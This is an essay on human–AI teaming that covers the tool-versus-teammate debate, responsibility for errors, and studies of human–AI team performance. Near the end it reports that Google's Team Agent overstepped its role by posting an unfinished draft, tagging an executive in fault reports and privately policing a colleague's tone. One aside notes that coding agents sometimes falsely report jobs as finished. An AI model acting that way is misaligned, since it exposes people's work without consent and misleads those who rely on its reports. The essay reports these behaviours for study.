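IHMC needed four people in the control room for one robot. One operated it, a co-pilot worked through a checklist based on mistakes from practice, and two others planned the run. The team found that a co-pilot could prevent many failures, so having one made sense at a competition with a $1 million prize. But a company with 1,000 robots could hardly afford four people for each.

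Help is worth having only if it saves more time than it takes. If a robot fails at one door in ten and each failure wastes ten minutes, it loses an average of one minute per door. If the operator spends 20 seconds on a check at each door and prevents 80% of the failures, the check saves 48 seconds per door, for a net saving of 28 seconds.

Now suppose engineers improve the robot until it fails at one door in 100. The average loss falls to six seconds per door, and the same check saves less than five. The check still takes 20 seconds, so it now slows the team down. But if a failure means the robot falls and takes eight hours to repair, the check saves almost four minutes per door and is well worth keeping.

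When a machine improves, a check that helped last year may now waste time. Designers should remove checks that are no longer worth the time they take, so that operators have more attention for the rest.

How many controls to give the operator is also open to debate. Atkeson and colleagues suggest that the best interface may be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button, because people make mistakes under pressure, but they also report that operators wanted to control the robot at many levels. IHMC gave its operators several views and many ways to control the robot, and needed the most obscure one in three of its five hose runs. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed controls but hide them until needed, and to give them only to people who have practised with them.

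### When a machine should work alone

Independence is the right design when help would arrive too late. A remote operator can't keep a robot upright with a half-second delay, and engineers on Earth can't respond in time to an emergency on a distant spacecraft. Independence is also right when the machine is reliable and its mistakes do little harm, as with a thermostat, or when something else can catch the mistakes, as the proof checker Lean does for mathematical proofs.

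Robots need more independence to recover from failures than most in the competition had. DARPA wanted machines for places too dangerous for people, yet many fell or got stuck and needed people to physically rescue them. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the teams that attempted every task, only their own and Carnegie Mellon's would have been useful in a real disaster over both days. By that standard, IHMC's falls on the first day matter more than its second-place finish.

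Even a machine that works closely with people must be able to act without them, because the connection can fail. Carnegie Mellon's robot lost contact with its operators during the driving task and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think the robot could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course. Their own robot lost at least six minutes in front of the stairs because nobody had programmed it to carry on when the connection failed.

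## Tool or teammate: the arguments

An operator and a disaster robot can depend on each other at every door even if no one has decided whether the robot is a teammate. The choice between "tool" and "teammate" still matters to people who write contracts, train staff or investigate accidents, because the two words imply different things about who is in charge and who is to blame. Both ideas date from the early 1960s, when few people had used a computer.

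### Licklider and Engelbart

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the teammate view to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the tool view to the engineer Douglas Engelbart.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that people would one day think with a computer the way you think "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own". When he recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by looking up information or plotting graphs. To compare six experiments, he spent several hours converting their data into the same form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. A computer could do this preparation, but only if it replied while the person was still thinking about the problem.

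Later accounts sometimes get Licklider's plan wrong. Tong calls the partnership "co-equal", but Licklider expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work and have a "clearly secondary status" in tasks such as diagnosis. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, says Licklider planned for "mechanically-extended man" to set the goals. Licklider used that phrase for an older arrangement, in which machines merely extended a person's arm or eye, and he wanted symbiosis to go beyond it.

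Licklider also thought the partnership would be temporary. He considered it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Claude found its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, which looks more like what Licklider expected to follow symbiosis than like symbiosis itself.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) asked how to make an individual more effective. He studied the person together with their tools, concepts, methods and, as Tong notes, training. A better display achieves little if its user keeps working in the old way. Engelbart intended his tools to change how people think, which made them unlike simple tools such as hammers.

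### What counts as a teammate

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass used research on human teams to assess whether robots have what successful teammates need. They argued that robots lack a sense of self and the humanlike mental models that let teammates anticipate each other. They concluded that people may therefore find robots untrustworthy and will reject them from their teams. That last prediction could fail even if the rest of the argument is right, since someone might work happily with a robot that has no sense of self.

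Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaborators must have similar status, meaning they are capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in how it reaches its ends, but at least one person always chooses those ends.

That last point does not fully separate machines from people, because employers also choose what their employees work on, and soldiers rarely choose their wars. Unlike machines, though, employees have interests of their own, can refuse an order and must answer for what they do. Robbins and colleagues base their case mostly on those differences.

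They also have an argument that holds under any definition. The person who chose the machine's goals may have different interests from the person working beside it, and most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. For example, a warehouse worker might mention a sore back to an AI "colleague" that records conversations, and the remark may reach a manager. The worker might have kept quiet if the system had been called "the company's monitoring software".

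Nancy Cooke, a professor at Arizona State University, defends the teammate view in McCarthy's online discussion. She defines a teammate as a member of a varied and interdependent team who has a distinct role and responsibilities and works towards a common goal. A teammate need not be human, resemble a human or be in control. Cooke and colleagues recommend thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, like working dogs. A search dog can smell what its handler can't and probably has a very different idea of what the search is for, but the two still work as a team, with the handler in charge.

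Dogs are a good counterexample to the claim that teammates must have similar status, but they are weaker evidence that machines can be teammates. A dog wants food, play and its handler's company, so it has its own reasons to cooperate. A handler can also get to know one dog over several years, while a company can change how an AI system behaves overnight with a software update.

Some definitions of a teammate are so broad that they hardly exclude anything. ARLIS (2021), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes planners responding to a natural disaster using software that projects future damage. The planners see the software as a dashboard, but ARLIS counts it as a team member. Christopher Miller, who supports the teammate view, points out in McCarthy's discussion that even a lever could arguably meet a definition based on common goals and different roles.

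Here is roughly how five candidates do under the three narrower definitions:

| Candidate | Comparable moral agency (Robbins and colleagues) | Humanlike mental models and a sense of self (Groom and Nass) | Interdependence, a common goal and a distinct role (Cooke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search dog | No | No | Yes |
| AI coding agent | No | Debatable | Yes, if a goal set by the user counts |
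| Disaster dashboard | No | No | Debatable |
| Lever | No | No | Only on a very loose reading |

Most of the dispute disappears once people agree on a definition. Cooke could accept that a coding agent has no moral agency, and Robbins and colleagues could accept that its user depends on it. They might still dispute whether a machine can share a goal or only pursue one that somebody gave it. A Waymo's software steers towards a safe arrival, but there is no good evidence that the car cares whether it gets there. Anyone who thinks that sharing a goal requires caring about it will say that the car and its remote agent have no common goal.

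Cooke and colleagues have also proposed treating being a team as a matter of degree, which they call "teamness", rather than a yes-or-no question. Folk dancers who move in pairs are more of a team than line dancers, who could each do the same steps alone, and people dancing separately in a club are hardly a team at all. This fits how interdependence varies in practice, but nobody can yet quantify teamness. *Future of Team Research* (2024) accepts that there is no longer a definitive answer to what a team is, and *A Quantitative and Empirical Study of the Dimensions of Teamness* (2025) still calls the dimensions along which teams vary "opaque".

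### Who answers for a mistake

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known critic of the teammate label. One of his arguments is that people who rely on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do "because they, not the machines, are responsible" (Shneiderman, 2021).

Calling the machine a teammate could obscure who is responsible for a mistake. When a team of five makes a mistake, people naturally divide the blame among all five. If one of them is a machine that can't pay compensation or lose its licence, part of the blame falls on nobody. Miller observes that people blame themselves when they hit their thumb with a hammer, but are more likely to blame a robot when it does something harmful. Blaming the robot would benefit its manufacturer.

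Defenders of the label reply that a team can have a human leader and fixed duties. The handler is responsible for the search dog, and a ship's captain is responsible for the ship even when someone else is steering. *Human-AI Teaming*, a report the US National Academies prepared for the Air Force in 2021 and 2022, takes this approach. Its committee used the idea of a team to organise research on how people and AI systems should work together, but held that people should have authority over the AI, for practical and ethical reasons.

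Naming a person as leader answers the objection that the teammate model must make people and machines equally responsible, but it helps only if that person can lead. The Waymo agent in Michigan had seconds to answer one question about one school bus. Other people had written the software, chosen the question and decided that a single answer was enough. Calling the agent the leader of a human–machine team would put the responsibility on someone who controlled very little.

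Calling a machine a tool can also misplace blame, because people usually hold a tool's user responsible. After the Uber crash in Tempe, that would have meant blaming the distracted operator, although Uber's decisions contributed to the crash too.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that people generally hold companies responsible although companies aren't human, and asks whether the same could apply to intelligent machines. In practice, the comparison is limited because a court can fine a company, which gives the people who run it a reason to behave differently, but an AI model has no money. Its owner would have to pay the fine, and the court could have fined the owner directly.

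*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* recommends judging the design of the collaboration as well as each party's actions. Two parties can each act reasonably and still cause harm together if neither keeps track of what the other is doing. For example, a remote agent might reply quickly because the car is supposed to reject bad advice, while the car follows the advice because the agent is supposed to have checked it. Whoever designed that arrangement should be held responsible for it.

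This suggests that writing down who is responsible for each duty before the system goes into use would be a better test than either label. For a robotaxi, the list would include who trains the agents, who decides which replies need a second opinion, and who can take the cars off the road. Installing something like a flight data recorder in every robot, as Shneiderman proposes, would help investigators find out which duty somebody failed to carry out. The record has to be accurate, though. Tesla, for example, reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes in which a remote operator had taken over.

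### Shneiderman's supertools

Shneiderman expects future machines to be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than partners. His main argument is about design, and it begins with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, on which every gain in automation comes with a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale with a chart that has automation along the bottom and human control up the side:

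| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone's camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for a shaking hand, while its user previews the picture, decides when to take it and can tap the screen to change the focus. Shneiderman considers this combination of high automation and high control the right aim for complex tasks that engineers don't understand well. It doesn't suit every task. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the satisfaction of doing it themselves.

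A system can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. A car that lets a drunk driver start the engine gives the driver too much control.

Shneiderman works through the four combinations for a device that gives morphine to hospital patients:

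- **Low automation, low control:** A bag drips a fixed amount.
- **High automation, low control:** The machine chooses each dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. None of these shows how much pain the patient feels.
- **Low automation, high control:** The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock then blocks the trigger, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and another limit caps the total over one to four hours.
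- **High automation, high control:** The patient squeezes the trigger, and software works out a suitable dose for that patient's condition. It prevents overdoses and explains why it is limiting the medicine. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps.

The last design does seem best, but it also shows a limit of the chart. If the patient squeezes the trigger and the software blocks the dose, the software controls whether that dose is given. For any single decision, more control for one party still means less for the other. A whole system can combine high automation with high human control because it involves many decisions, which a designer can divide between people and machines. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* describes this division in aviation. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots control the aircraft from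 minute to minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers plan maintenance from week to week.

Placing a machine on the chart is also hard because there is no agreed measure of control, though Shneiderman acknowledges the need for one. He considers an elevator a good example of both qualities, since passengers choose a floor and can see their progress. A robotaxi passenger similarly chooses a destination and can follow the route on a screen. Yet in 2020 Shneiderman judged that self-driving cars had too little human control, and doubted that passengers would be able to read or sleep in them within the decade. Waymo's record on serious crashes counts against that forecast. His suggestion that regional centres would supervise thousands of cars has proved more accurate, though Waymo's agents only answer requests.

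Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said the chart did not offer a new perspective, according to the NZ Herald. The roboticist Robin Murphy thought it was imperfect but knew of nothing better. The idea can be useful even if it is old, because it corrects the common mistake of assuming that a more capable machine must leave its user with less to decide.

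Shneiderman rejects the suggestion from Johnson and colleagues that computers can be "co-active partners". But the two sides give designers such similar advice that an engineer could build much the same control screen from either. Shneiderman wants machines to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, while Johnson and colleagues want them to be observable, predictable and directable.

The tool and teammate views differ more on initiative. In public debates in 1997, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued for software agents that act first because they know their user's interests, and Shneiderman argued for software that waits for its user to choose. The kind of agent Maes described is now common. Claude Code, for example, takes many steps without asking. The teammate view is more useful for deciding when such an agent should interrupt its user or question its instructions. Shneiderman's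 principles are more useful once the agent is acting, because they call for a visible record of progress and actions that the user can reverse.

Whether designers think of a machine as a tool or a teammate can also affect what they build. Shneiderman dislikes the idea of a home robot that clears an older person's table and loads the dishwasher. He would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the table so that the person can slide the plates in, which is simpler and keeps the person active. But someone who can't lift a plate may still need the robot, so a designer would have to ask who the customers are before choosing between the two.

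### What the word "tool" can hide

Michael Rayo of Ohio State University objects that the word "tool" hides how these machines affect their users' thinking. In McCarthy's discussion, he argues that a machine that draws a conclusion from data and presents it belongs in a different class from machines that don't, and that designers should treat it differently. Such a machine can frame a problem for its user and make some things easier to notice and others harder.

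If a program marks one suspicious spot on a medical scan, the doctor looks there first and may search the rest less carefully. A designer who thinks of the program as a magnifying glass will test whether its marks are accurate. A designer who follows Rayo will also test whether doctors using the program find the tumours it failed to mark. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests also testing how well doctors do when the program is switched off.

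Shneiderman can reply that his idea of a tool was always broader than a simple instrument. He wants displays that encourage people to ask better questions, and he lists loss of skill and fading vigilance among the remaining difficulties. Engelbart, too, expected tools to change how people think. So Rayo's argument shows that AI shouldn't be treated as an ordinary tool, but it doesn't show that anyone should call it a teammate, and he doesn't draw that conclusion.

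In the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers better understand human-machine relationships* (2021), Jason Metcalfe, one of the researchers, blames the view of AI as a mere tool for the assumption that either a person or an AI will do a job. The researchers instead compare people and machines by how much time is available, how certain the information is and how complex the problem is. A machine does better on simple problems when time is short, while the hardest problems need both. This is a good argument for combining people and machines, but Shneiderman makes a similar one while calling the machines tools.

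Margaryan defends the word "tool" but accepts some of Rayo's concern. Her essay, published on the website of the Oxford Internet Institute, where she is a visiting fellow, gives her own view. She was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on itself, which current machines cannot do. She cites Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that people should develop AI systems as intelligent tools that help human beings flourish, not as substitutes for human agency.

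Harari and Margaryan partly mean different things by "agent". To an engineer, software that takes many steps towards a goal is an agent, whether or not it reflects on itself. Margaryan also warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into their AI tools and lose some of their own autonomy. A hammer doesn't pose that risk, so even on her account "tool" needs a good deal of explanation before it describes AI well.

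### People treat machines socially anyway

People often respond to machines as if they were people, whatever the machines are called. Nass helped to establish this in research on computers as "social actors", which provides some of the best support for the teammate view, although he doubted that robots could be teammates. Miller considers this tendency a strong reason to allow the teammate model. If users already bring expectations from human teamwork, designers can learn from research on human teams and build machines that meet those expectations.

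Others see the same facts as a reason for caution. Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University points to research in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice made people trust it more and see it as more competent, though it drove no better. A friendly voice can therefore push people towards over-trust on the chart of ability and permission. The National Academies' report also warned that trivial features can make a machine seem to have advanced abilities it lacks.

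People's social response to machines is also incomplete. Tulk Jesso notes that people punish other people for unfair treatment but don't regard the same treatment from a computer as unfair. She thinks people lose the impression of a humanlike mind as soon as a machine does something mindless. She also worries that humanlike machines could lead people to treat their human teammates worse, though she doesn't report this as a finding.

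Evidence that people react socially to machines supports designing with those reactions in mind, but doesn't establish that designers should encourage them. A car's voice could use the driver's social instincts to correct their trust by sounding less sure when the software's confidence estimate drops, while a voice that was always cheerful would exploit the same instincts to sell the car.

*Constructivist psychology principles of human–AI collaboration* cites the advice to "treat AI like a person" when working with it. This may well get better answers from a language model, since the model learned from text that people wrote for each other. But talking to a machine like a person doesn't determine who should be in charge or who answers for the result.

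Shneiderman thinks language and imagery should present machines as powerful appliances or as devices that people operate from a distance, not as intelligent teammates. He calls the remotely operated devices "tele-bots" in a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, and fears that the promise of a perfect teammate will leave users deceived and disappointed. But his preferred words can mislead too. "Tele-bot" fits 1X's NEO when a remote worker in a headset uses it to fold laundry, but it poorly describes an agent that runs for hours without input.

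### Positions in between

Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons proposed in 2018 that researchers study "teammate-likeness", meaning how far a person perceives a machine as a teammate rather than a tool. This depends partly on how capable and well-meaning the machine seems, how much the person and machine rely on each other, and how richly they communicate. Lyons says in McCarthy's discussion that many machines are tools but may be teammate-like at times. This fits a coding agent that corrects spelling in the morning and helps plan a new product in the afternoon.

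Researchers can measure teammate-likeness with a questionnaire instead of arguing about words. But the questionnaire measures perception, so a company could raise a machine's score by making it chattier and more flattering. A high score is therefore not evidence that the machine coordinates well.

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) prefer to think of the machine as a "sidekick", modelled on characters such as Batman's butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work itself and makes the rest easier for the hero, without taking over. Their early version had three rules: learn the user's preferences, anticipate their needs and remain discreet. Six later principles include automating work that doesn't need a human brain, fitting into the user's routine and choosing simplicity over cleverness.

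Bruni and colleagues describe three prototypes for the US military. ALFRED searches and summarises hundreds of thousands of documents for intelligence analysts, CHEWBACCA shows junior aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions in augmented-reality glasses, and MAVERICK helps missile-defence analysts explore simulation data. They say the sidekick metaphor led to design ideas that other approaches would not have produced. However, they did not compare it with another approach, and two of them work for Aptima, which owns the trademark "Sidekick".

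Discretion is the riskiest of the butler's qualities. If ALFRED quietly leaves out a document because it predicts the analyst won't need it, the analyst may never know the document existed. This is close to the "strong silent automation" that Woods warned about. The later principles reduce the danger by requiring transparency and letting users switch the help off, but a designer who takes the butler analogy too literally could easily hide information the analyst needs.

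Others combine the two vocabularies. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for schoolteachers, bases its "Human–AI Collaboration" section on Shneiderman's work, although it notes that he resists calling AI a partner. Under the framework, teachers should make full use of what the AI can generate while keeping their authority over it. The combination is coherent as long as "collaboration" means only working together, though Robbins and colleagues would still object that the word suggests the AI is an equal.

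Rayo proposes using neither label and instead designing the joint activity itself. This suits engineers, who can work from a list of who needs to see, predict and direct what. It is less useful to a nurse or driver who is new to the machine and wants to know what to expect.

Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University suggests that people could introduce machines by explaining what they can do for their users and to them. He compares this to introducing you to an uncle who had had a stroke. He would explain that the uncle understands everything but sometimes can't find the right word, and you would wait longer for the uncle's answers. Someone introducing a coding agent might explain that it works quickly, asks before it deletes anything, and sometimes reports that a job is finished when it isn't.

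## What studies of human–AI teams have found

Researchers can measure how well people work with a machine, but they can't settle by experiment whether it deserves to be called a teammate. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a team and what they compared it with.

### Five kinds of team

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers that reported experiments on human–AI teams. One paper contained two experiments, which made 54 in all. Hughes and Habli classified them by how the members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how information travels. Five combinations covered 42 of the 54:

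| Kind | Studies | Members | How they work | Roles | Leader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | One after the other | Different | Usually the person | An AI suggests what a picture shows and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | All together | Different | Shared | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a reconnaissance mission |
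| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member | In a cooking game, one can chop and the other can fry |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | The same | Shared | Both drive cars in a football video game and pass the ball |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All together | The same | Shared | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

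"Ad hoc" means that the team forms for a single task, and "equanimity" seems to mean that the members have equal roles.

The most common kind is the assistant that advises a person in charge, which appears in about a third of the studies. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, put its share at nearly half, perhaps because they confused it with another figure from Hughes and Habli, the 46% of studies that a strict definition of a human–AI team would exclude. That definition excludes assistants because they are hard to tell apart from tools, and the two kinds with equal roles because it requires each member to have unique abilities.

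Results from one kind of team may not apply to another. A researcher can use the picture task to learn when people accept a suggestion, but that is little help to someone playing the football game, who has to guess whether the AI is about to go for the ball. Because the two teams have almost nothing in common beyond consisting of one person and one AI, a review that averages their results could produce advice that suits neither.

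The sample also leans towards games and simple classification tasks, mostly in simulations. Hughes and Habli searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", so they missed studies of "human-autonomy teams". One of them did all the coding.

### Two benchmarks

Researchers commonly judge a human–AI team's performance in two ways. If the team does better than the person working alone, they call the result human augmentation. Human–AI synergy is harder to achieve because the team must also do better than the machine working alone.

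Suppose a doctor and an AI examine the same 100 scans. Alone, the doctor gets 70 right and the AI gets 90. When the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision, the doctor gets 82 right, which is 12 more than the doctor alone but 8 fewer than the AI alone.

This can happen even if the doctor catches some of the AI's mistakes. Say the doctor corrects four of its ten errors but overrules it on 12 scans where it was right. The team then gets 90 + 4 − 12 = 82 scans right. To pass the harder test, the doctor has to correct more wrong answers than the number of right ones they overrule. If they had overruled only two right answers, the team would have scored 92.

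A team can pass the easier test, which is to outperform the person working alone, without any real teamwork. If a doctor scores 70 alone and the AI scores 90, the doctor could gain 20 points by copying every answer from the AI. A company can use this test to find out whether its staff benefit from an AI system. To find out whether the staff improve on the system, it also has to test the system by itself, which most studies don't do.

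A person may still be worth keeping on a team that does no better than the AI alone. The experiments usually measure performance on one task over a short time, so they can't show who would notice an unusual failure, or whether a doctor working with AI would still be able to read scans in five years.

### A drone crew with a software pilot

An older line of research instead compares AI partners with human ones. In 2018, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers reported an experiment in which crews of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each crew had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who coordinated by text message. In some crews the pilot was software, which the researchers called a synthetic teammate. In others it was an inexperienced person or an experimenter who knew the job well.

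Crews with the software pilot did about as well on the whole mission as crews with an inexperienced human pilot, but dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot did best.

The result was impressive for its time, because the software had to adapt its flying to two people's work. But a novice is a low standard, and comparing the software with the experienced pilot better shows what it lacked. Its command of language was also very limited by today's standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

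### What the pooled experiments show

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone applied both benchmarks to a large body of research. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread:

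| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, the average team passed the easier test but failed the harder one. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 would put the average team ahead of about 70% of people working alone. The shortfall on the harder test looks larger for generative AI, but the margin of error for the new figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the shortfall may not have changed.

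The 2026 figure of −0.35 is based on much less evidence than the +0.53, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

The harder test is also slightly biased against teams. It compares the team with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in the experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. With 50 people per group and no true difference between the groups, this would make the team look about 0.08 worse. The bias could account for part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

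Results differed greatly between experiments, and nearly all of that variation seems to reflect real differences in the tasks, people and systems rather than chance. A particular team may therefore do as well as its AI or better, even though the average team did worse.

Team performance depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In the 2024 review, teams tended to outperform both members when the person was better, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the 2026 review, people improved most when the AI was better than they were. These findings are compatible because a person advised by a much better AI will improve a lot but may still do worse than the AI alone by overruling it too often.

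This suggests that as AI improves, teams will pass the easier test by a wider margin but find the harder one more difficult, unless people get better at judging when to defer to the AI. The pooled results probably lag behind current AI, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies, and publication can take years. For example, one of the experiments described below used GPT-4 in mid-2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026.

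Teams also did better on both benchmarks when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This is weak evidence that dividing the work helps, because the researchers tested many such factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 review. They searched and screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from another company then rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The human authors' checks were also small, so some errors may remain, but they would have to be common and lean in one direction to reverse the main result.

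### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Field experiments with real work are especially useful because laboratory tasks can be artificial. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports one they ran at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They analysed the work of 791 employees who spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as Baby Care and Oral Care. The best proposals would go to the heads of those units.

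The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know which group a proposal came from scored its quality from 1 to 10. The gains below are in standard deviations, compared with people working alone without AI:

| Group | Proposals | Gain in quality |
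|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When AI was available, adding a second person barely raised average quality, and the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance.

A second person may still have helped produce outstanding ideas. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with 6% from people working alone without AI. Pairs with AI also did better than individuals with AI, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

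Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff proposed market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI. People who did not regularly develop products also gained from AI, by 0.32 standard deviations, while pairs of such people without AI gained almost nothing. People who used AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration.

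Groups with AI were worse than pairs without it at choosing their best idea. Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for the groups with AI and 20% for a random choice. The groups with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. Using AI to generate ideas and then having two people choose between them without it might work well, but the experiment did not test this.

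The proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long. Judges may have been right to prefer the extra detail, but length can make a proposal look more thorough than it is. The groups with AI had an hour of training on it and a set of recommended prompts, so the gains may be smaller for employees who only get access.

The experiment had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether employees using the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself. This matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Their prompts and choices may have added a lot, or the AI might have produced equally good proposals on its own.

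Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the AI acted as a "cybernetic teammate" because it provided some of the benefits of a human partner. The results support the claim about benefits, but they can be described without calling the AI a teammate. Few people would call a spreadsheet a colleague, even though it can let one accountant do the work of two.

### Making advertisements with an AI agent

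Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave an AI agent more freedom than the AI in the Procter & Gamble study, which answered prompts. They built an online workspace in which the agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, as a person could, but only a human could submit the finished work.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The teams made 11,024 ads. Human judges rated the ads, and the researchers then ran ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times.

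The results were mixed:

- Teams with an AI produced 50% more ads per worker.
- Their text was better but their images were worse.
- Their ads were more alike.
- On X, ads from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

The 50% figure is for output per person, with a person and an AI counted as one worker and two people as two. If two people make ten ads, or five each, a person with an AI would make seven and a half. That is a quarter fewer ads per team, but it takes half the human labour. This would suit an employer who pays by the hour, as long as the lack of variety didn't matter.

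People working with an AI sent 56% more messages than people working with another person, and a larger share of these were instructions, suggestions and plans. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work. Human pairs spent more of their conversation building rapport and expressing concern.

In Ju and Aral's study, friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with lower productivity and worse ads in teams with an AI. Messages about the task were associated with better results from the AI. On this evidence, a user would do better to give an AI clear directions than to make small talk with it as they might with a colleague. However, Ju and Aral did not randomly assign people to be friendly, and those who chatted more may have been less interested in the work.

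Like the drone experiment, this one compares an AI partner with a human partner. It doesn't test either benchmark, because neither the people nor the AI worked alone.

### A proactive agent in Google's teams

Both field experiments used temporary teams, so they could not show what happens when an agent joins an established team. Qadri and colleagues studied this at Google, where more than 20 teams used a system called Team Agent over five months. It had its own account, read group chats and shared documents, and could act without being asked, for example by reporting a software fault after reading a discussion about it, scheduling a meeting, or sending someone a private message. Its developers instructed it to be friendly, so that people would engage with it as a teammate.

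The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. One user called the agent a "lifesaver". In one case, the agent found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the team's technical leads approved it. The agent also found a fault in a way that one user thought no human would have tried.

Many of the failures came from unwritten rules:

- The agent treated old notes as current policy. It left comments all over one team's documents about supposed contradictions between versions, and developers lost part of a morning dealing with them.
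- It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate fault reports, as though an executive would fix them.
- When a colleague asked how a poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its creator did not want anyone to see.
- It mistook a lively debate for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting. Somebody then had to turn the meeting down.
- It replied to requests for help without solving them, and colleagues stayed silent because they assumed that someone was dealing with the problem.

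Even an agent that was good at software could have failed in these ways. The failures resemble the problems of common ground and attention that Klein and colleagues described in 2004. The last failure is a particular problem for anyone who counts an agent's replies as help, because a useless reply could be worse than no reply.

Users disagreed about what the agent was. One user said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human," while another team gave it a name and female pronouns. Some people liked its emojis and encouragement, but others found them false or unsettling. It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent, which one user compared to an intern taking orders from nine people.

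The agent's friendly manner became a problem when it started to comment on people's behaviour. It privately messaged one person about the tone of a sarcastic joke, and another user began to feel they had to be positive all the time. Several people felt watched, and one said they had moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent could not see. The agent collected much the same data as email and chat systems already did, but people noticed it more because it commented on what they did.

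Several users thought an agent should earn its freedom to act. They compared it to a new employee, who gets easy tasks at first and more independence after doing them well. One complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams limited the agent to low-risk work in their own chats, where they could correct its mistakes.

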